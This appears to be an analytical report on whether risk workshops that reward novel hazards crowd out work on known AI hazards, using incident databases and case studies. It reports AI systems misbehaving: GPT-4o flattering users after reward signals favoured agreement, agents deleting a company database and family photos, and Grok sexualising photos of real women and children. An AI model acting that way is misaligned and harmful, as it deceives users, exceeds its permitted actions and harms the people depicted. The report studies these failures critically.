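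The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists security flaws and attacks, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency among the risks most widely covered in the documents it reviewed. The welfare of AI systems and multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, are among the least covered. The neglected hazards in these documents are therefore mostly newer ones, the reverse of what critics say about workshops. A workshop that looked for multi-agent failures would be filling a gap in coverage.

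The pattern has exceptions. Environmental harm is also among the least covered risks, although it is a long-standing concern, and neither discrimination nor false information made the top five. A lack of documents also doesn't mean a risk is minor, since Saeri and colleagues' experts put the centralisation of power among the five most severe risks, and it too is near the bottom for coverage.

A language model classified the documents, so the results depend on its accuracy. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* reports that the team compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to find coverage wherever a text used governance language. "Governance failure" ranks among the most covered risks in the results, but an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warned readers to disregard that finding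 because the model did not interpret the category well enough. Most of the documents also come from the United States, and many are proposals.

A document can cover a hazard without doing much to control it in practice. Suppose 300 of the documents cover privacy well. If, to use invented fractions, a third of those have become law, half of these laws bind the companies that hold the data, and regulators check compliance with half of those, that leaves 25 laws. That could be enough, since one well-enforced law can do more than 50 proposals, but readers can't determine from a count of documents whether it is. The MIT charts at least let users separate enacted documents from the rest. The next step would be to find out who inspects what and how often they find a failure.

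Prompt injection belongs to security, one of the most covered categories, but nobody has solved it, and a regulation can't supply the missing fix. A rule about default passwords could work very well if somebody checks that devices comply.

### How developers and funders divide their effort

A count of research papers is the closest thing to a record of how AI developers divide their effort. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six American universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, mainly alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) and testing, while attention to problems that appear in use, such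 as bias, waned. Strauss and colleagues also found large gaps in research on false statements, misinformation and addictive features.

This fits the critics' suspicion that familiar harms are neglected, and Weedon complained about several of the neglected topics. But it doesn't show that attention moved to novel hazards. Testing a model before release can include checks for familiar hazards, such as leaked data or well-known attacks. Companies might publish less about bias because they fear lawsuits, or because the work has moved from researchers to product staff, who seldom write papers. Attention may also have fallen only as a share of a growing total. If a company goes from 20 papers on bias out of 100 to 30 out of 300, the share drops from 20% to 10% even though it published more papers on bias.

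No AI developer, government institute or large funder appears to have published a breakdown of staff or spending between known and emerging hazards in 2025 or 2026. Isolated figures are available for the cost of searching for new flaws, such as the $500,000 prize fund for OpenAI's contest, but they don't show what the money would otherwise have paid for.

This is hard to measure partly because new and old hazards overlap, as when an engineer builds a filter against a new form of prompt injection. A company could avoid arguing about which hazards are new by publishing how many hours its staff spend on problems that have been open for more than 90 days, and how many such problems remain. Most engineering teams could get these figures fairly easily from the software they already use to track repairs.

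Which team the hours came from would also matter. Microsoft's red team finds flaws and leaves product teams to fix them, so its search for new hazards need not take time away from repairs. Any loss would occur later, if a product team prioritised an exciting new finding over an old one, and an audit of the red team's budget would not detect it.

### A study that would test for crowding out

A randomised trial could answer the question reasonably well. A large developer, or several together, would randomly assign product teams to three groups. The first group would hold workshops with a novelty criterion. The second would hold workshops of the same length but score hazards only by severity and likelihood. The third would wait six months for their workshops.

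Before the lottery, the researchers would list each team's known hazards and keep that list fixed, so that a team couldn't make its record look better by relabelling a new hazard as an old one. For the next six months they would record the hours and money spent on the listed hazards, the number of tests, the time taken to repair each fault, and how often old incidents recurred. Hours alone could be misleading, because a team might spend less time on repairs after finding a quicker way to do them. The researchers should also count the hours people spent in the workshop.

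If effort on known hazards fell only in teams whose workshop rewarded novelty, the critics would be right to blame the rule of rewarding novelty. If it fell equally after both kinds of workshop, the cause would be the time workshops take, whatever they reward. If teams that had held a workshop did more about known hazards than teams still waiting for one, the workshops would be increasing work on those hazards.

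The trial would have to be fairly large. A standard formula gives the number of teams in each group needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of a given size:

teams per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² × (1 − r²) ÷ d²

Here d is the fall in hours, s is the standard deviation (how much teams typically vary around the average), and r is the correlation between a team's hours before and after. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the usual 5% limit on false alarms and the 80% chance of detection. Suppose teams spend an average of 100 hours a month on known hazards, with s = 30 and r = 0.8. Detecting a fall of 10 hours would take about 51 teams per group, or 153 in all. Detecting a fall of 20 hours would take about 13 per group.

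Teams that share engineers would have to go into the same group, since a workshop for one could take hours from another. That would require more teams. A smaller company could still compare how its teams changed after a workshop with how similar teams changed without one, as in the example of companies A and B. The answer would be less certain, but it would still be based on measured hours and repairs.

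## Harm from known hazards and the causes of neglect

Nobody appears to have run a trial like that, so the best evidence for now comes from past failures. Incident databases give a rough idea of how much recorded AI harm comes from hazards that were already known. A few investigations also explain why an organisation left a known hazard unfixed.

### What incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near harm from AI systems, and its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that reported incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were reported in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Far more people began using AI in those years, so the rise doesn't show that the technology became more dangerous to each user.

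Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the database's new entries by theme every three months. The table combines 109 entries from February to April 2026 with the 148 that Atherton sorted for May to July:

| Theme | February–April | May–July | Share of all 257 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 22 | 27 | 19% |
| Political influence and misinformation | 16 | 25 | 16% |
| Errors in legal, news and other formal records | 10 | 19 | 11% |
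| Robotaxis and other physical systems | 7 | 18 | 10% |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 | 9% |
| Sexual images and abuse | 11 | 12 | 9% |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 | 9% |
| Chatbots and personal harm | 9 | 11 | 8% |
| Policing and other public-sector decisions | 7 | 8 | 6% |
| Gambling, jobs, prices and profiling | 3 | 5 | 3% |

(The themes changed slightly between the two periods, so two rows combine neighbouring categories.)

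Most of these entries involve old hazards, though the tools are new. In two of the scams, for example, criminals used AI to make images of missing dogs and asked the owners to pay a vet's bill. The agents and cybersecurity row looks newest and makes up 9% of the entries. It includes agents that deleted a company's live database and a folder of family photos. Before chatbots became popular, few people expected them to reinforce delusions, so a stricter count might treat the chatbot row as new too, which would bring the share to 17%. Between 83% and 91% of the entries therefore concern hazards that were well known before the harm occurred.

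That sorting is rough, and a category's share of the entries doesn't measure its share of the harm. One entry covers a Taiwanese romance-scam ring that allegedly took about $28 million from more than 20,000 people. Another covers a name-reading system that skipped and mispronounced graduates at a college ceremony in Arizona.

The counts also depend on where the editors looked. Atherton searched Kosovo's local news for older cases, and 14 of the 25 political entries for May to July come from there. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews found that 132 of 346 incidents from 2025 involved fraud. Cybernews used the same database, so its count has the same biases.

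The OECD runs a monitor with over ten times as many entries, about 19,565 by early December 2026. This is partly because it draws on news articles and includes hazards that have not yet harmed anyone. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more coverage.

Incident databases probably understate the share of harm that comes from familiar hazards, because they favour events that attract attention. An agent that wipes a hard drive is more likely to make the news than another wrong answer from a benefits chatbot. But the databases record only past incidents, so these figures can't show that novel hazards deserve little attention.

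### What AI developers report about misuse

AI companies see some harm that never reaches the press, because they can investigate the accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) draws on more than 40 networks of accounts the company had disrupted since February 2024. Criminals and propagandists were mostly adding AI to methods they already used. In its cyber cases, OpenAI found no evidence of new tactics. One group sought help with phishing emails, and another worked on code for stealing passwords from browsers. The company's next report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), again mostly covers scams and covert influence operations.

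OpenAI has an interest in finding that its models gave criminals nothing new. It also can't see how people use an answer after they leave ChatGPT, or how they use other companies' models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the opposite bias, towards novel cases. Anthropic chose what it calls the "most notable and novel" activity it had found, and cautions that these cases aren't typical. Even so, much of the activity exploited familiar weaknesses. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. The criminal used credentials from this search and a similar one on GitHub to get into most of the companies whose breaches Anthropic confirmed. Leaving credentials in code, like keeping default passwords,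 is a well-known mistake that is usually easy to fix.

AI did let criminals exploit such a mistake faster. In one case, attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Attackers can now exploit a weakness within hours when a company might once have had days to notice it, so a familiar hazard can be more dangerous than it was last year.

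Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, tried to measure how much of this activity was new. They used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, to classify what users did on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. All 13,873 observations fitted a category in the catalogue.

This result is weak evidence that nothing was new, because analysts who describe each action by its nearest existing category will seldom find an action without one. Guru and colleagues also think the catalogue misses the most important change. The user they rated most dangerous employed 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each employed a similar number. This user differed in having an AI agent that linked the techniques together and chose many of the next steps without a person, which the catalogue has no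 entry for.

The dataset leaves out banned accounts about which Anthropic had too little detail, so it may not represent all misuse. In the dataset, the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

A security team that read only the count of familiar techniques would rightly keep fixing the usual weaknesses. But it could still be too slow, because it would have prepared for attackers who need days to move from one step to the next.

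### Four questions about a failure

Databases rarely record why an organisation had no control in place. For that, a reader needs an investigation, and can put four questions to it:

1. Did the organisation know about the hazard beforehand?
2. Did it know how serious the harm could be?
3. Did it leave the hazard without adequate control?
4. Did the pursuit of novel hazards cause this, or did cost, speed, commercial pressure or unclear ownership?

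If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the organisation neglected a known and serious hazard. For the fourth, critics of risk workshops need more specific evidence, such as evidence that a manager moved engineers from an old flaw to a newly fashionable one, or that a committee dropped the old flaw because everyone had heard of it.

### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI published a fuller review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in May.

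The fault arose in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal can reward flattery. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

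Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the scoring puts an honest answer 4 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.5 points. Any one change leaves the honest answer 2.5 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.5.

OpenAI knew about the hazard. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, researchers were studying users' emotional reliance on the model, and the company's published rules for its models discouraged flattery. But the company seems to have only partly understood how serious the hazard was. According to the review, OpenAI had seen less use of the model for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and this use was not a primary focus.

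None of OpenAI's tests before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the small group of users who received the update early liked it, so OpenAI released the update.

OpenAI's safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it checked its most advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally. OpenAI does seem to have taken dramatic hazards more seriously than a mundane one like sycophancy. But cyberattacks and biological weapons were familiar concerns too, and nothing in the review suggests that testing for them took staff or money away from a sycophancy test. OpenAI blames its trust in user ratings and a process that didn't treat personality as a reason to stop a release.

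The testers who noticed the problem had been using the model freely, without a fixed list of faults to look for. They found a familiar hazard that the standard measurements had missed, but managers overruled them. Giving more weight to this kind of open-ended testing would have helped.

OpenAI wrote its own review within days of the failure, so the review is weak evidence about motives the company might not want to discuss. Releasing a product because users like it is consistent with commercial pressure. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and let behavioural problems block a release. The incident database also has an entry from March 2025, before the update, about a man whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before a suicide attempt. If the allegation is right, withdrawing the update didn't remove the whole hazard.

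### Sexualised images from Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available on the social network X. Around the start of January 2026, users were posting photographs of women, and in some cases children, and asking Grok to undress them. Atherton lists a case in which users had it sexualise pictures of Renée Good after her killing in Minneapolis. An entry from the end of January describes users asking Grok to reveal the faces of children and women in photographs from the Epstein files.

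xAI clearly knew about this hazard. Its acceptable-use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In August 2025 journalists had reported that Grok's video tool, which had a "spicy" setting, would produce topless clips of Taylor Swift. The harm to victims was no mystery either, since several countries had already passed laws against such images.

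The company's response suggests that it could have acted earlier. On 9 January it limited image requests in replies on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse the tool but didn't make the images any less harmful. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for subscribers. This restriction came within two weeks of the scandal, so it probably didn't depend on a scientific breakthrough. It may not have been complete, though. Atherton has an entry dated April about a man in Pennsylvania who allegedly used Grok to make sexual images of children, although the images could be older than the entry.

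Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. xAI has published nothing like OpenAI's review, so outsiders can't tell who decided to release the feature with so few limits, or why. Judging from the product, a commercial motive is plausible, because the "spicy" setting offered users something that rival companies refused to provide. There is no public evidence that xAI's staff were too busy with unfamiliar hazards to think about this one.

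### Uber's fatal test crash

The best-documented case predates ChatGPT. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Fortune (2019) quoted investigators' finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

The full report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is a little more precise. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents for the American government.) The software could predict that somebody would cross in the middle of a road, but only after it had consistently identified them as a pedestrian. It never identified Herzberg as one, and instead switched between classifying her as "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".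 Each switch discarded the record of where she had been, which left the software little basis for predicting that she would walk into the car's path.

The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 miles an hour (19.8 metres a second). Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and allowed it to build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach, during which the car would travel about 25 metres and slow to 14.9 metres a second. The rest of the stop would take:

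14.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16 metres

The car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it could have stopped if it had begun braking about two seconds before the impact. The software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

Uber knew that people cross roads in the wrong place. Its test drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely, and the company trained them with motorised dummies that stepped into the road. Its cars had covered this route about 50,000 times. The danger of hitting a pedestrian at 40 miles an hour was also obvious.

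Uber relied on the driver to make up for the software's limits, but it had weakened that protection as well:

- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking, because the car's radar might interfere with Uber's equipment. Tests after the crash suggested that the Volvo's system could have prevented the collision or reduced the speed.
- In autumn 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Uber told investigators that this let it run more test cars and that a new tablet had made the second person's work simpler.
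- It seldom checked the video of its drivers. It had still caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in under a year, so it knew about this hazard too.

The driver in Tempe was streaming a television show, and the NTSB named that distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision. Uber's self-driving division employed over 1,000 people but had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations was responsible for both safety and running the tests. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode. Most were minor, but they gave the company plenty of reason to appoint a safety manager.

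After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's automatic braking could stay on. It also reprogrammed the software to account for jaywalkers and to keep the record of an object's path when its label changed. These repairs took nine months, during which the company tested no cars on public roads. That loss of testing time helps to explain why nobody made the changes sooner.

Uber was pursuing a novel product, which is different from looking for novel hazards. The NTSB describes a wish for more test cars, a shortcut around a technical problem and unclear responsibility for safety. It doesn't describe engineers who ignored jaywalkers because they were looking for more unusual hazards. A workshop with no novelty criterion might have put jaywalkers at the top of the list, but the drivers' training already covered them, and the software still had no good way to handle them.

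### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefits. Families lost homes and savings. Part of the process was automated. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that gave each application a risk score and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who received no explanation of the score. The Dutch data protection authority found that the system used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator, and ruled that this was discriminatory.

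Discrimination by nationality was an old hazard with laws against it. The wider harm became known later, but still years before the government acted. In 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped on suspicion, and urged the authority to compensate them. The same year, one of the authority's lawyers wrote a memo concluding that it had treated parents wrongly. The authority didn't follow the lawyer's advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

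A parliamentary committee set out the causes in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Politicians wanted tougher action on fraud, and the anti-fraud work had to recover enough money to justify its cost. Officials applied the law so strictly that a small paperwork error could cost a family its entire benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted this strict interpretation until 2019. The committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, none of whom had used their authority to stop the harm.

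The case partly resembles what critics describe, because a vivid story changed official priorities. In 2013 a television programme revealed that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim Dutch benefits, and the outrage added to the demand for tougher checks. But benefit fraud was as familiar as wrongful accusation, so novelty doesn't explain why the authority worried so much more about fraud. The fraud story attracted attention, it involved public money, and the people harmed by the response had little political influence.

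### The Binance theft

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, which it had also blamed for a $1.5 billion theft from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025. According to Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, using sham job interviews and hijacking one of the company's AI tools.

In *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026), security executive Ori Segal says the AI tool was the only new element in the Binance hack. The other steps needed no AI. Fake recruiters and stolen access were hazards that any large exchange knew about, and the Bybit hack had shown how much they could cost.

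This is one security executive's reading, and it supports both sides. If Binance had controlled the old hazards, the thieves might never have reached the AI tool. But a team that checked only for fake recruiters and stolen passwords could have overlooked what an intruder could do with the tool. The public accounts describe how the thieves got in, but not how Binance divided its security budget or why its defences failed. Any claim that novel hazards distracted the company, or that the company ignored them, would be a guess.

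### Failures to imagine

Other investigations have blamed organisations for focusing too much on familiar dangers. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024), found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had planned for influenza for years, and its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011.

The public National Risk Register of 2017 included new diseases other than influenza, but put the deaths in a bad outbreak at up to 100, compared with up to 750,000 for influenza. Those figures gave planners little reason to provide for mass testing or contact tracing. They had identified the hazard but underestimated its size by a factor of more than a thousand. The inquiry recommended that the government regularly use outside red teams to challenge its assumptions, which suggests holding more such exercises rather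 than fewer.

Even so, part of the failure was ordinary neglect. The government had not acted on many of the lessons from a large influenza exercise in 2016. It had also paused some of its pandemic work to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. Ministers did move staff from an old hazard to a newer worry, but they did so because of a deadline they had created themselves, not because anyone at a workshop had asked them to look for something unfamiliar.

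The 9/11 Commission (2004) found that the American government had failed in imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and called the failure of imagination the most important. Aviation officials had considered a suicide hijacking in 1999 but thought it unlikely, since hijackers usually wanted to bargain for the release of prisoners. Crews were therefore taught to cooperate with hijackers. The commission wanted the government to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", and a foresight workshop is one way to do so.

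The 9/11 Commission also found more ordinary mistakes. The CIA knew by early 2000 that at least one of the future hijackers had a visa for the United States, but nobody put him on a watchlist until August 2001. Adding him sooner wouldn't have required more imagination. Hindsight also makes the warnings about suicide hijackings look clearer than they were.

A few years ago, an AI system that could break into a company's network by itself was still speculative. By November 2025 Anthropic had documented a spying campaign in which an agent carried out much of the work against real targets. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the newest models could break into a hardened simulated company network unaided, though with safeguards off and nobody defending the network. An organisation that had dropped this hazard from its list in 2022 because there had been too few incidents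 would have had very little time to prepare.

### The answers side by side

The table leaves out AI intrusion, because it is a general trend and not a failure by one organisation:

| Case | Hazard known? | Seriousness known? | Left without adequate control? | Cause of the neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Yes | Partly | Yes | Trust in user ratings, informal review |
| Grok images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not established; commercial motive plausible |
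| Uber crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | More test cars, a technical shortcut, no safety manager |
| Dutch benefits | Yes | Yes, by 2017 | Yes | Political pressure, savings, shared responsibility |
| Binance theft | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Not established |
| UK pandemic planning | Yes | No | Yes | Focus on influenza, unfinished work |
| September 2001 attacks | By some officials | No | Yes | Lack of imagination, poor sharing of information |

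The record doesn't show that the pursuit of novel hazards caused the neglect in any of the seven cases. It doesn't establish any cause for Grok and Binance, so the fairer count is none out of five.

Five failures are too few to rule out novelty-seeking as a common cause. Even if they were a random sample, novelty-seeking could cause up to 45% of all such failures and still have at least a 5% chance of appearing in none of the five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). They aren't a random sample, because each became famous enough for somebody to investigate or review it. The investigators also had no reason to ask what else the staff had been working on. To test the critics' claim, an inquiry could request the minutes of the organisation's risk workshops and the safety team's timesheets for the year before the failure.
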